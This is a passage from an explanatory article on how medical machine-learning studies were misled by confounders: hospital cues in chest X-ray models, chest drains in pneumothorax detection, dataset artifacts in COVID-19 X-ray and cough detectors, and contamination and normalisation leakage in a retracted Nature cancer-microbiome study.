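Zech and colleagues then made heatmaps to see which parts of an X-ray the network used to identify images from the NIH. The metal tokens that mark left and right stood out, because hospitals use different ones, and so did the corners of the image. But the network could have identified the hospital even with the tokens covered. When the researchers divided the image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This count is approximate because the information the network uses for each region overlaps somewhat with that for others. They suspected that the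 network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Networks could also tell departments apart. One correctly sorted all 6,254 portable test X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient wards and the emergency department. The researchers only worked out why when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

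Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives examples of how this can affect a diagnosis. One NIH patient had signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network rightly ranked the X-ray high for pneumonia risk, above 97.5% of the others, but the heatmap showed that the strongest evidence came from the bottom edge of the picture. Two of the most suspicious areas of the lung had counted against pneumonia. On other X-rays, the printed word "PORTABLE" raised the predicted risk. Zech chose these examples, so they can suggest which cues the network may use but are less useful for measuring their effect.

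### How much the hospital gives away

The software had labelled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a partial-input baseline whose only input was the name of the hospital. It ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient and had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

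The paper does not derive that figure, but a rough calculation made here from its published counts comes close. If a tie between a sick and a healthy patient counts as half, the AUC of a rule that gives only two possible answers is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of pneumonia cases that the rule calls positive, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of other cases that it calls positive. Here "positive" simply means "from Mount Sinai". Mount Sinai had 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and the NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without, so

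$$\text{TPR} = \frac{14{,}515}{14{,}515 + 1{,}353} \approx 0.915, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{27{,}881}{27{,}881 + 110{,}767} \approx 0.201$$

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1 + 0.915 - 0.201}{2} = 0.857$$

The small gap from 0.861 probably arises because the published figure uses only the test images, where the proportions differ slightly.

The same counts help explain the network's 0.931. If you pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the pooled data, there are four possibilities:

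| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Result of ranking by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

If a network ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and did only as well within each hospital as the real network did (AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH), its overall AUC would be about 0.929, almost the same as the published 0.931. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia patient and one patient without pneumonia, in which the pneumonia patient is ranked higher. This network would rank all pairs correctly when only the pneumonia patient came from Mount Sinai, 80.5% when both patients did, 73.3% when both came from NIH, and none when only the pneumonia patient came from NIH.

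This calculation shows that recognising the hospital could account for the high score, but not that it did. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that pneumonia was rare at the NIH, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled test, well above its score at either hospital, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker.

### Changing the gap on purpose

Zech and colleagues therefore varied the difference in prevalence directly. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed from sample to sample. They trained and tested a network on each sample, then tested it again on the Indiana images. The third column below is not in the paper and was calculated by applying the formula above to these samples.

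| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Network's AUC, same hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The wider the gap between their rates, the higher the network scored on them. This also happened when the NIH had the higher rate, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain it. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue for pneumonia.

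The evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana scores fall as the gap grows, but with only 39 cases, their margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, 0.815. The larger and more varied training set may have helped it there, even though its score of 0.931 was inflated.

In a later study, *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) trained models on combinations of four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, adding images from a second hospital lowered accuracy for the patient group the model handled worst, even though the test included that hospital. They attributed this to hospital-specific marks that had become linked to disease. Balancing the data did not always fix the problem.

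None of this shows that CheXNet's own pneumonia score came from recognising a hospital. All of its images came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital could not have helped it rank one patient above another. It may have used cues within the NIH data, such as the word "PORTABLE", but the dataset does not record which X-rays were portable, so Zech could not measure how much such cues mattered.

### Chest drains

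Pneumothorax provides a stronger case against CheXNet's scores. In this condition, air leaks into the space around a lung, and doctors commonly insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let it out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint. Even the CheXNet paper's example of success with pneumothorax is an X-ray of a patient with a chest drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a trained network that Zech had made public. It followed CheXNet's procedure and closely matched its results. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's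 AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The overall score therefore mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a detector would be most useful for untreated cases.

A lung collapse serious enough to need a drain may also be easier to see, so the gap alone does not prove that the network relied on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its models consistently predicted pneumothorax with more confidence when an X-ray showed a drain, across datasets and whether or not the patient had the condition.

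Testing at a second hospital might not have revealed this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network that detects drains could score well at all of them. Zech's blog post makes the same point about portable X-rays, which indicate a very sick patient at any hospital.

Researchers still have to work around the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main experiment on another dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. It did so partly because so many of the NIH's positive images show patients after treatment.

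### Hip fractures

Several of the same researchers then looked for cues within a single hospital system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. The data also covered the patient, such as age, weight, pain and recent falls, and the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

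The model could predict all 20 variables from the image to some extent. It identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Hospital procedures alone predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

To test whether the model detected fractures or only the circumstances around them, the researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose images without fractures that matched them in more and more ways.

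| How the images without fractures were chosen | Model's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex profile | 0.76 |
| Also matched on weight, pain and falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other procedures | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model was guessing. Matching only age and sex, which might seem a reasonable precaution, would have revealed nothing.

However, the model was weak. Its training set had only 572 images with fractures, and each X-ray was input at 299 by 299 pixels and then reduced to ten numbers, which may not have left enough detail to show a thin break in a bone. Badgeley and colleagues also applied the matching test to a stronger detector that William Gale, Oakden-Rayner and others had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random test set and the fully matched one.

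The Adelaide detector was trained on more fractures, and it first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which it kept at high resolution. Cropping removed the edges of the X-ray, where many cues about the scanner are. The Adelaide test was less demanding because fewer variables were available for matching, but a score that high makes the kind of failure found at Mount Sinai unlikely. Medical image models can therefore avoid relying on hospital cues.

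### Who found the problem

Most of the people who found these artifacts were doctors or training to be doctors. Zech was a medical student and his senior co-author, Eric Oermann, was an instructor in neurosurgery, according to Imaging Technology News (2018). Oakden-Rayner is a radiologist. They had the clinical knowledge to recognise that a portable X-ray is taken when a patient is too ill to move, and that a drain is present only once the diagnosis has been made.

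They also had data that most critics lacked. The NIH and Indiana images were public, and the CheXNet paper mentions the Indiana collection. But anyone using only those two sets would have compared an AUC of 0.750 with one of 0.725 and found no significant difference. Mount Sinai's X-rays added thousands of pneumonia cases and a very different prevalence of the disease. Privacy rules prevent the hospital from releasing the images, so outsiders cannot repeat the central experiment exactly.

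How long the correction took depends on the result in question. Zech's preprint appeared about eight months after CheXNet, but it demonstrated a fault in pooled data, which CheXNet had not used. For pneumothorax, Oakden-Rayner pointed out the drains in a blog post on 18 December 2017, five weeks after CheXNet appeared. Measurements of how much the drains affected a CheXNet-style network came in September 2019, 22 months after the original paper.

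### Is the hospital legitimate evidence?

Some researchers object that a model need not work everywhere. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* argues that developers should adapt tools to the local population, and that performance across all populations is probably unattainable and even undesirable, because it reduces precision. *Machine Learning in Health Care* describes a model for a bowel infection, *Clostridium difficile*, in which some of the top risk factors at one medical centre were protective at another. A model that relies on patterns specific to its own hospital could still help there. Doctors also suspect pneumonia more readily in a patient from intensive care.

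The score of 0.931 still overstates how well the detector would work in practice. A hospital uses a detector on its own patients, so recognising the hospital doesn't help tell which of them have pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the pooled network would have scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for one trained only on the hospital's own images.

Knowing which department an X-ray came from could in principle help predict pneumonia within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. But nearly all the portable X-rays came from the wards, so by the formula used above, sorting patients by department would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

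The hip data are a better test because the hospital's procedures were informative there. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working without a doctor could benefit from using such cues. But a doctor who uses the system as a second opinion already knows the patient's age and that someone marked the X-ray as urgent. If the model's score reflects the same facts without the doctor realising it, the doctor will count them twice.

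They simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the other data as if the two were independent. With patient data, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient data together. Adding hospital procedures raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. Double counting therefore lowered the AUC slightly, but the combined predictions were still better than those made without the image (0.79 and 0.87). The simulation used a statistical formula in place of a doctor, so it is unclear how much double counting would worsen real radiologists' predictions.

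## COVID-19 detection from X-rays and coughs

When COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, the Mount Sinai results had been public for more than a year and a half, so anyone training a network on chest X-rays could have known that it might learn to recognise the hospital. Dozens of teams still built COVID-19 detectors using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, which meant a network could separate the two groups by recognising the collection alone. Programs designed to detect the infection from coughs had a related fault, caused by how people joined the studies.

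### Where the X-rays came from

Cohen, Morrison and Dao started the first public collection of COVID-19 X-rays designed for training neural networks, and described it in March 2020 in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. To protect patients' privacy, they gathered only images that were already public. Other teams searched in the same places. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) describes adding 60 X-rays from 43 journal articles and another 32 from Radiopaedia, a reference website for radiologists.

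By late April, Cohen's collection held only 144 frontal X-rays. A network also needs examples of people without the disease, and most teams took these from older collections, such as the NIH's or a set of 5,863 children's X-rays on the data-science website Kaggle. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) list some early results in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 healthy people. Apostolopoulos and colleagues reported 93.5% on a larger set with 224 COVID-19 images. The network in *COVID-Net* (2020) reached 92%, though only 31 of its 231 test images showed COVID-19.

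Narin's healthy X-rays all came from the Kaggle set and were of children, so a network could have scored almost perfectly by distinguishing children from adults. COVID-Net's developers had used a visualisation method to check that their network relied on relevant parts of the image. But according to Maguolo and Nanni, the healthy X-rays in COVID-Net's original dataset were also of children.

Teams that collected their own images had more modest results. Castiglioni and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.80. A Spanish group got 97% accuracy on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones, and its network could not detect infected people without symptoms. One would expect this pattern from a network that detects lung damage.

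### Diagnosis with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how well a neural network could identify an X-ray's source with most of the lungs hidden. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square 300 pixels wide over the middle, leaving a border of shoulders, corners and printed marks. They then trained AlexNet, a network from 2012, to tell which of four collections an image came from.

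The classifier distinguished Cohen's COVID-19 images from the NIH's images with an AUC of 0.928, from a Stanford collection with 0.987, and from Kaggle's images of children with 0.993. Evening out the contrast, cropping the images to similar proportions and using a smaller black square lowered these figures only slightly, to between 0.92 and 0.97.

In a further experiment, the lungs stayed hidden and the network had to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, but the comparison images in the test came from a collection not used in training. The AUC was now 0.68 with the NIH images, 0.62 with Stanford's and 0.36 with the children's, which is worse than guessing. The network had apparently learned to recognize the familiar collections and classified anything else as COVID-19, including X-rays of children taken years before the pandemic.

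This shows that a high score on such data is no evidence that a network can find the disease, although, as with any partial-input baseline, it does not prove that COVID-Net or another published detector used the cue. Maguolo and Nanni recommended that every paper using Cohen's images also report how well a model could recognise an image's source. They posted this correction only about a month after the first detectors appeared.

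### What the networks relied on

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington looked for direct evidence of shortcuts in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They call the arrangement of the early datasets "worst-case confounding". If every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another, knowing the collection is enough for an AUC of exactly 1. In the Mount Sinai study, by contrast, the hospital predicted the diagnosis imperfectly. Janizek noted that methods for reducing weaker associations do not work on a perfect one, since the data contain no counterexamples.

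Researchers at the University of Washington designed a network representative of those in dozens of papers and trained hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The networks did very well on held-out images from the original dataset, but the university's Allen School (2021) reported that their accuracy fell by half on images from new hospital systems. Networks trained on a second dataset, with images from a single region, lost about as much accuracy when tested elsewhere. This was surprising because researchers had assumed that data from similar sources would be less prone to this problem.

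Researchers then used heatmaps and image-generating networks to find which features mattered to the detection networks. These included text markers, the tokens for left and right, the corners of the image, the patient's position and the edge of the diaphragm. The detection networks used these features in addition to, or instead of, the lungs, so some may also have picked up real signs of disease.

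Derek Driggs and colleagues at Cambridge trained a network on scans of people lying down and standing up. Because the sickest patients could not stand, the network learned to predict severe illness from posture. Other networks learned the fonts that particular hospitals used for labels, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021).

### Sixty-one papers

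The Cambridge group also reviewed the field in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020). They searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the review in 2021.

| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
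| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough to reproduce | 61 |

A review of 61 papers found that none of their models was of potential clinical use. Fifty-four of the papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Sixteen took their comparison patients from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, and commonly failed to mention this. Forty-seven tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One team believed it had done an external validation but had tested on a collection that contained its training images.

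That mistake was easy to make because people kept repackaging the same images. Roberts and colleagues describe "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine several collections under a new name. One of these datasets combined a collection with another that already included it, so the same X-ray could end up in both the training and the test data.

MIT Technology Review overstated the review's conclusion. It reported that the team had looked at 415 tools and found none fit for clinical use, but the team examined only 61 in detail. They excluded 258 relevant papers, including some from leading journals, because the descriptions were incomplete, and said explicitly that this was not a judgement of a model's quality. For some of the 61, too, the conclusion means that nobody had shown the model to be reliable, not that the team had found it relying on an artifact.

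The epidemiologist Laure Wynants led a separate review of 232 algorithms of more varied kinds, published in the *British Medical Journal*. Her team also found none fit for use, though they considered two promising.

### Speed as a defence

Defenders of this work usually argue that people were dying and researchers used the only public data available. The critics accept part of this argument. Roberts and colleagues attribute several of the faults to the urgency of the crisis, and it is hard to blame Cohen's group for publishing a small collection quickly.

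Urgency is a poor excuse for skipping the checks. Maguolo and Nanni ran such checks within weeks, using public images and an eight-year-old network. Some teams also had better data, since about half of the 61 papers used private images, most often from mainland China. Wynants argued that the rush was wasteful because hundreds of groups built nearly identical models and made the same mistakes instead of testing existing models. Many teams also lacked either the medical knowledge to notice flaws in the data or the statistical knowledge to correct for them.

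Some researchers adapted. By November 2020, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez had compiled more than 79,500 images for *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* and tested how differences between sources affected their network. The version that isolated the lungs before analyzing the image scored lowest but was the easiest to explain. Isolating the lungs does not fully solve the problem, because Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray can be used to identify the hospital. COVID-Net's developers do not appear to have answered their critics directly, but *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) introduced a new network and a dataset of 16,656 patients from at least 51 countries. Radiologists also checked which parts of the image the new network used.

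The number of hospitals that used these tools is unclear. At least one network, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the Allen School could not establish whether they used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. Wynants, who was more worried, told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors and that doctors sometimes could not tell her which software they used. She feared that some tools had harmed patients, but did not point to a documented case.

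Cohen's collection is still in use. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) takes both its 478 COVID-19 images and its 190 images of other pneumonias from it. The paper keeps each patient's images on one side of the split and states that the dataset is small and comes from mixed case reports. Taking both groups from the same collection is much better than comparing adults with children, although different contributors may still have supplied the two groups.

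### The cough test

In September 2020, three MIT researchers reported that a program could recognise COVID-19 from a cough recorded on a phone (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020, *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*). They had collected the recordings that April and May through a website, where volunteers around the world recorded their coughs and reported their own symptoms and diagnosis. The researchers took everyone who reported having COVID-19 and an equal number of randomly chosen others, 5,320 people in all, and kept a fifth for testing.

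Among people who said they had taken an official test, the program flagged 98.5% of those who were infected (its sensitivity) and cleared 94.2% of those who were not (its specificity). For people without symptoms, the figures were 100% and 83.2%.

MIT's *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* described people coughing into a phone every day before going to "a classroom, a factory, or a restaurant". The World Economic Forum (2020) republished the story. The Miami Herald's *Artificial intelligence can detect asymptomatic COVID-19 coughs, MIT says. Here's how* reported that the program identified nearly 99% of coughs from infected people.

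Daily screening would have been difficult even if every figure had been right. Suppose 10,000 people without symptoms use the program and 1% of them are infected. It would flag all 100 infected people, but also 16.8% of the other 9,900, or about 1,660. Only about one in 18 people with a positive result would have the virus. To limit false alarms, Laguarta and colleagues proposed testing people in groups of 25 and raising an alert only if several coughs in the group came back positive.

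The program's design also gave reason to doubt its results. One part had first been trained to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, which it did with 86% accuracy, and this part contributed more than any other to detecting COVID-19. Laguarta and colleagues thought it detected changes in the lungs. But if a program can identify someone's language from a cough, it can also make a better guess at their country, and infection rates differed greatly between countries that spring. The researchers had not balanced the groups with and without COVID-19 by country. They defended the lack of demographic balance by saying that their sample reflected who would volunteer to use such a tool.

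In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis using only Cough Recordings*, an appraisal of the paper, Johns Hopkins called the method promising but asked whether it had any value beyond other cheap screening methods, such as asking about symptoms. A large British study later tested this for audio classifiers in general.

### How recruitment became audible

In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from 67,842 people in England as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. Of these people, 23,514 had tested positive for the virus in a PCR test, the standard laboratory test. Participants read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times and coughed.

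Most of the infected participants came through the national testing service, which people generally used because they felt ill. Many of the uninfected came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. People with a blocked nose, which is easy to hear, were therefore far more likely to be infected in this dataset than in the general population. If the two recruitment routes attract different people, infection can also be correlated with traits it does not cause, such as age.

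Coppock and colleagues show how strong the effect is by calculating how well one could detect infection by asking only whether a person has any symptoms.

| How people joined | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the British study | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| At random from the public (illustrative) | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Matched on symptoms | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

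When the researchers split the participants at random, as earlier studies had done, the best audio classifier, a neural network applied to the spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846, which was no better than that of the single question.

### Matching the participants

To remove the effect of recruitment, the researchers built a test set in which infected and uninfected people were matched on every relevant characteristic they had measured. They grouped participants who had the same recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers on six items, such as cough, sore throat and asthma, then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group. This gave 907 of each, and none of the matched characteristics could help to tell them apart.

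On these matched participants, the AUC fell to 0.619. Training on matched participants as well raised it only to 0.635. Some of the remaining performance above chance may come from unrecorded differences, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. Two exploratory analyses suggested this, but the researchers call them inconclusive.

Testing the classifier on new participants would not have exposed the artifact, because they had joined by the same routes as the earlier ones. On participants who joined after 29 November 2021, the classifier scored 0.818 before matching and 0.621 after it.

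The comparison with a symptom checker used a test population resembling the general public, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that used questionnaire answers and basic facts such as age had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio classifier. A model that used both reached 0.787. The audio did add some information, so the title's "no evidence" is slightly too strong. But when Coppock and colleagues estimated how many infections each method would prevent, adding the audio helped under some assumptions and hurt under others.

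They repeated the comparison on recordings that Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) had collected through an app for *Sounds of COVID-19*, their study of how biases affect such tests. The symptom model scored 0.81 on these recordings, and the audio classifiers scored 0.68 and 0.66.

Matching on symptoms is arguably too strict, because COVID-19 does cause coughs, and a program that detects a cough is detecting a real effect of the disease. Coppock and colleagues answer that people already know when they are coughing, and a questionnaire is simpler than a recording. They accept that audio could be useful for passive monitoring or when people have a reason to lie.

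The study also provides less evidence about infected people without symptoms, whose detection was the MIT program's main selling point. Only about 7% of the matched participants, roughly 127 people, had no symptoms. The researchers tested neither MIT's program nor its recordings, so they did not directly refute the 98.5% figure. They showed that the way participants are recruited can by itself produce a high score, and MIT's data, which came from volunteers who reported their own diagnoses on a website, were much less protected against this than the British data.

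### What became of the cough tests

Laguarta and colleagues wrote in 2020 that trials were under way in several hospitals and that a large company had agreed to try the tool. They do not appear to have published results from either, or a reply to the later criticism. Other groups continued this research. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting COVID-19*, a review of work up to August 2021, found 24 studies and eight apps. By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had counted 93 papers on detecting the infection from sound, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90.

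Coppock and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2022, just over two years after the MIT paper. Critics of the X-ray detectors had taken about a month, but they could use public images. Matching required tens of thousands of recordings with confirmed test results and details of each person's symptoms, which few groups outside a government could have collected.

The British recordings are now public, and developers train new classifiers on such data. *SympCoughNet* combines coughs with reported symptoms, which is sensible given the finding that symptoms account for most of the classifiers' performance. But it says that efforts to minimise confounding in the British dataset let models learn sounds that the disease causes. This is true of the matched subset at most, because a classifier can still score about 0.85 on the full dataset by detecting symptoms.

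## Cancer diagnosis from microbial DNA: a retracted Nature paper

The artifacts in the X-ray and cough studies came from how people gathered the data, but in a study that claimed to recognise cancers by their microbes, the researchers' own processing seems to have introduced them. *Nature* published the study in March 2020 and retracted it in June 2024. By then other groups had based more than a dozen papers on its data.

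### Thirty-three cancers

A few microbes cause cancer, as papillomavirus does in the cervix. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) made the much broader claim that most major cancers carry their own characteristic mix of microbes, and that traces of this mix in the blood might reveal the disease.

The group, led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego, used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government database of genetic material from 33 types of cancer. Sequencing machines read this material in short fragments, called reads. The researchers removed the reads that earlier processing had matched to the human genome and compared the rest with a library of almost 60,000 microbial genomes. They counted how many reads in each of 17,625 samples matched each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species).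 They adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories, then trained a classifier for each cancer to distinguish it from all the others.

Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, according to the summary in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Some used only blood samples. In a smaller experiment on blood plasma, Knight's group also distinguished 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma from 69 people without cancer.

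The paper had been cited 610 times when it was retracted, as Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reported. Knight had co-founded the company Micronoma in 2019 to turn the findings into cancer tests. It raised $17.5 million, and in January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its lung cancer test a "Breakthrough Device" designation, which speeds up development, according to The New York Times (2023).

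### Shrimp viruses and seaweed bacteria

Abraham Gihawi, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of East Anglia, told the newspaper that the study had at first looked like "an incredible proof of concept". He changed his mind when he and his colleagues looked at which microbes the classifiers relied on. The table gives some of the top-ranked genera that *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) listed from the most strictly decontaminated version of the data.

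| Cancer | Top-ranked genus | Where it is normally found |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenal gland | *Hepandensovirus* | Shrimp and other crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Eye (uveal melanoma) | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |
| Cervix | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |

One classifier, for liver cancer, did make biological sense. Its top genus includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of the disease.

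Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer also pointed out that only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than a rule that never diagnoses the cancer in question. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier for a rare cancer can rank patients well without being more accurate than such a rule. Adrenal tumours, for example, made up 0.44% of the samples, so a rule that never diagnoses them is right more than 99% of the time even though it detects none of them.

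The strange microbes at the top of the list suggested that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis, though they did not by themselves invalidate the classifier. Gihawi's group then worked with Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, whose laboratory had developed Kraken, the program Knight's group used to match reads to microbes. Together they reported two separate faults.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

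Nearly all the genetic material in a tumour sample is human, so even a small fraction left in by mistake can outnumber the microbial material. Knight's group started from the reads that did not match the standard human reference genome, but that reference was incomplete and the matching is imperfect. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancers with a newer, complete human genome and found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

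These reads should have matched nothing in a library of microbes. But many microbial genomes in public databases are unfinished drafts, and some contain stretches of human DNA that were accidentally included and labelled as bacterial. Kraken assigns a read to a microbe if it finds an exact match of at least 31 DNA letters. Knight's library included many drafts and left out the human genome, so a human read that matched one of the mislabelled stretches was counted as bacterial.

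Gihawi, Ge and colleagues recounted the reads using a library that contained only finished bacterial genomes and the human genome. In 156 bladder samples, the average number of *Streptococcus* reads fell from 560,000 to 36, and *Mycobacterium* reads fell from 411,000 to 6. Among entries with at least ten reads in the original table, the original count was at least ten times too high in 98.5% of those for bladder cancer, 97.9% for breast cancer and 92.9% for head and neck cancer.

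This comparison used both a stricter filter for human reads and a different library. Data from one bladder tumour separate the two effects. The original table listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads for this tumour. The critics compared the reads left after the old human filter with a library of 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes and found more than 1.4 million matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the library and used the same reads, the matches fell to 10,792.

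### How zeros acquired a label

Miscounted human reads explain why the table was full of bacteria, but not why a shrimp virus could be used to identify adrenal cancer. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. The information about cancer type entered the data when the researchers normalised the counts (rescaled them to remove differences between laboratories) using two statistical methods, Voom and SNM.

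Such a step can encode the diagnosis in the data. Suppose laboratory A sequences two adrenal tumours, laboratory B sequences a lung tumour and a breast tumour, and none of the four contains a certain virus. Because zero has no logarithm, the program adds 0.5 to every count before taking logarithms, so each zero becomes $\log_2 0.5 = -1$. It then finds that laboratory A's values average 0.2 too high across all microbes, and subtracts 0.2 from all of that laboratory's values.

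| Tumour | Laboratory | Raw reads | After the logarithm | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal 1 | A | 0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Adrenal 2 | A | 0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Lung | B | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Breast | B | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

After the adjustment, a classifier can identify adrenal cancer perfectly by checking whether the value for a virus that no patient has is below −1.1. The adjustment program had no access to diagnoses, but it used each sample's laboratory, which was a confounder, and turned it into a cue for the classifier. This is leakage, even though no test sample was in the training set.

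Something similar happened to the real data. The normalisation gave 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers exactly the same value for the shrimp virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A rule that diagnoses adrenal cancer at or below that value finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags about 0.4% of the other samples. By the formula used above for the hospitals, its AUC is

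$$\frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.004}{2} \approx 0.95$$

In their first response, Knight's group argued that the differences in these values, about 0.006, were too small to matter. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer replied that this kind of classifier can build a rule from a small difference, and the ranking of the virus supports their argument.

To test how well such traces alone could distinguish cancers, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original classification code. The median classifier detected 94% of its cancer's cases and correctly rejected 90% of the other tumours. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the AUC was at least as high as in the original paper.

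The critics did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer suspected the adjustment for sequencing centre, because particular centres had handled particular cancers.

### The original team's defence

In February 2024, Knight's group published a long reanalysis, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They begin by objecting that the complete human genome did not exist when they did the original work. This is a fair defense of the filter, but it does not excuse leaving the human genome out of the library, since an incomplete version was available and would have caught many of the stray reads.

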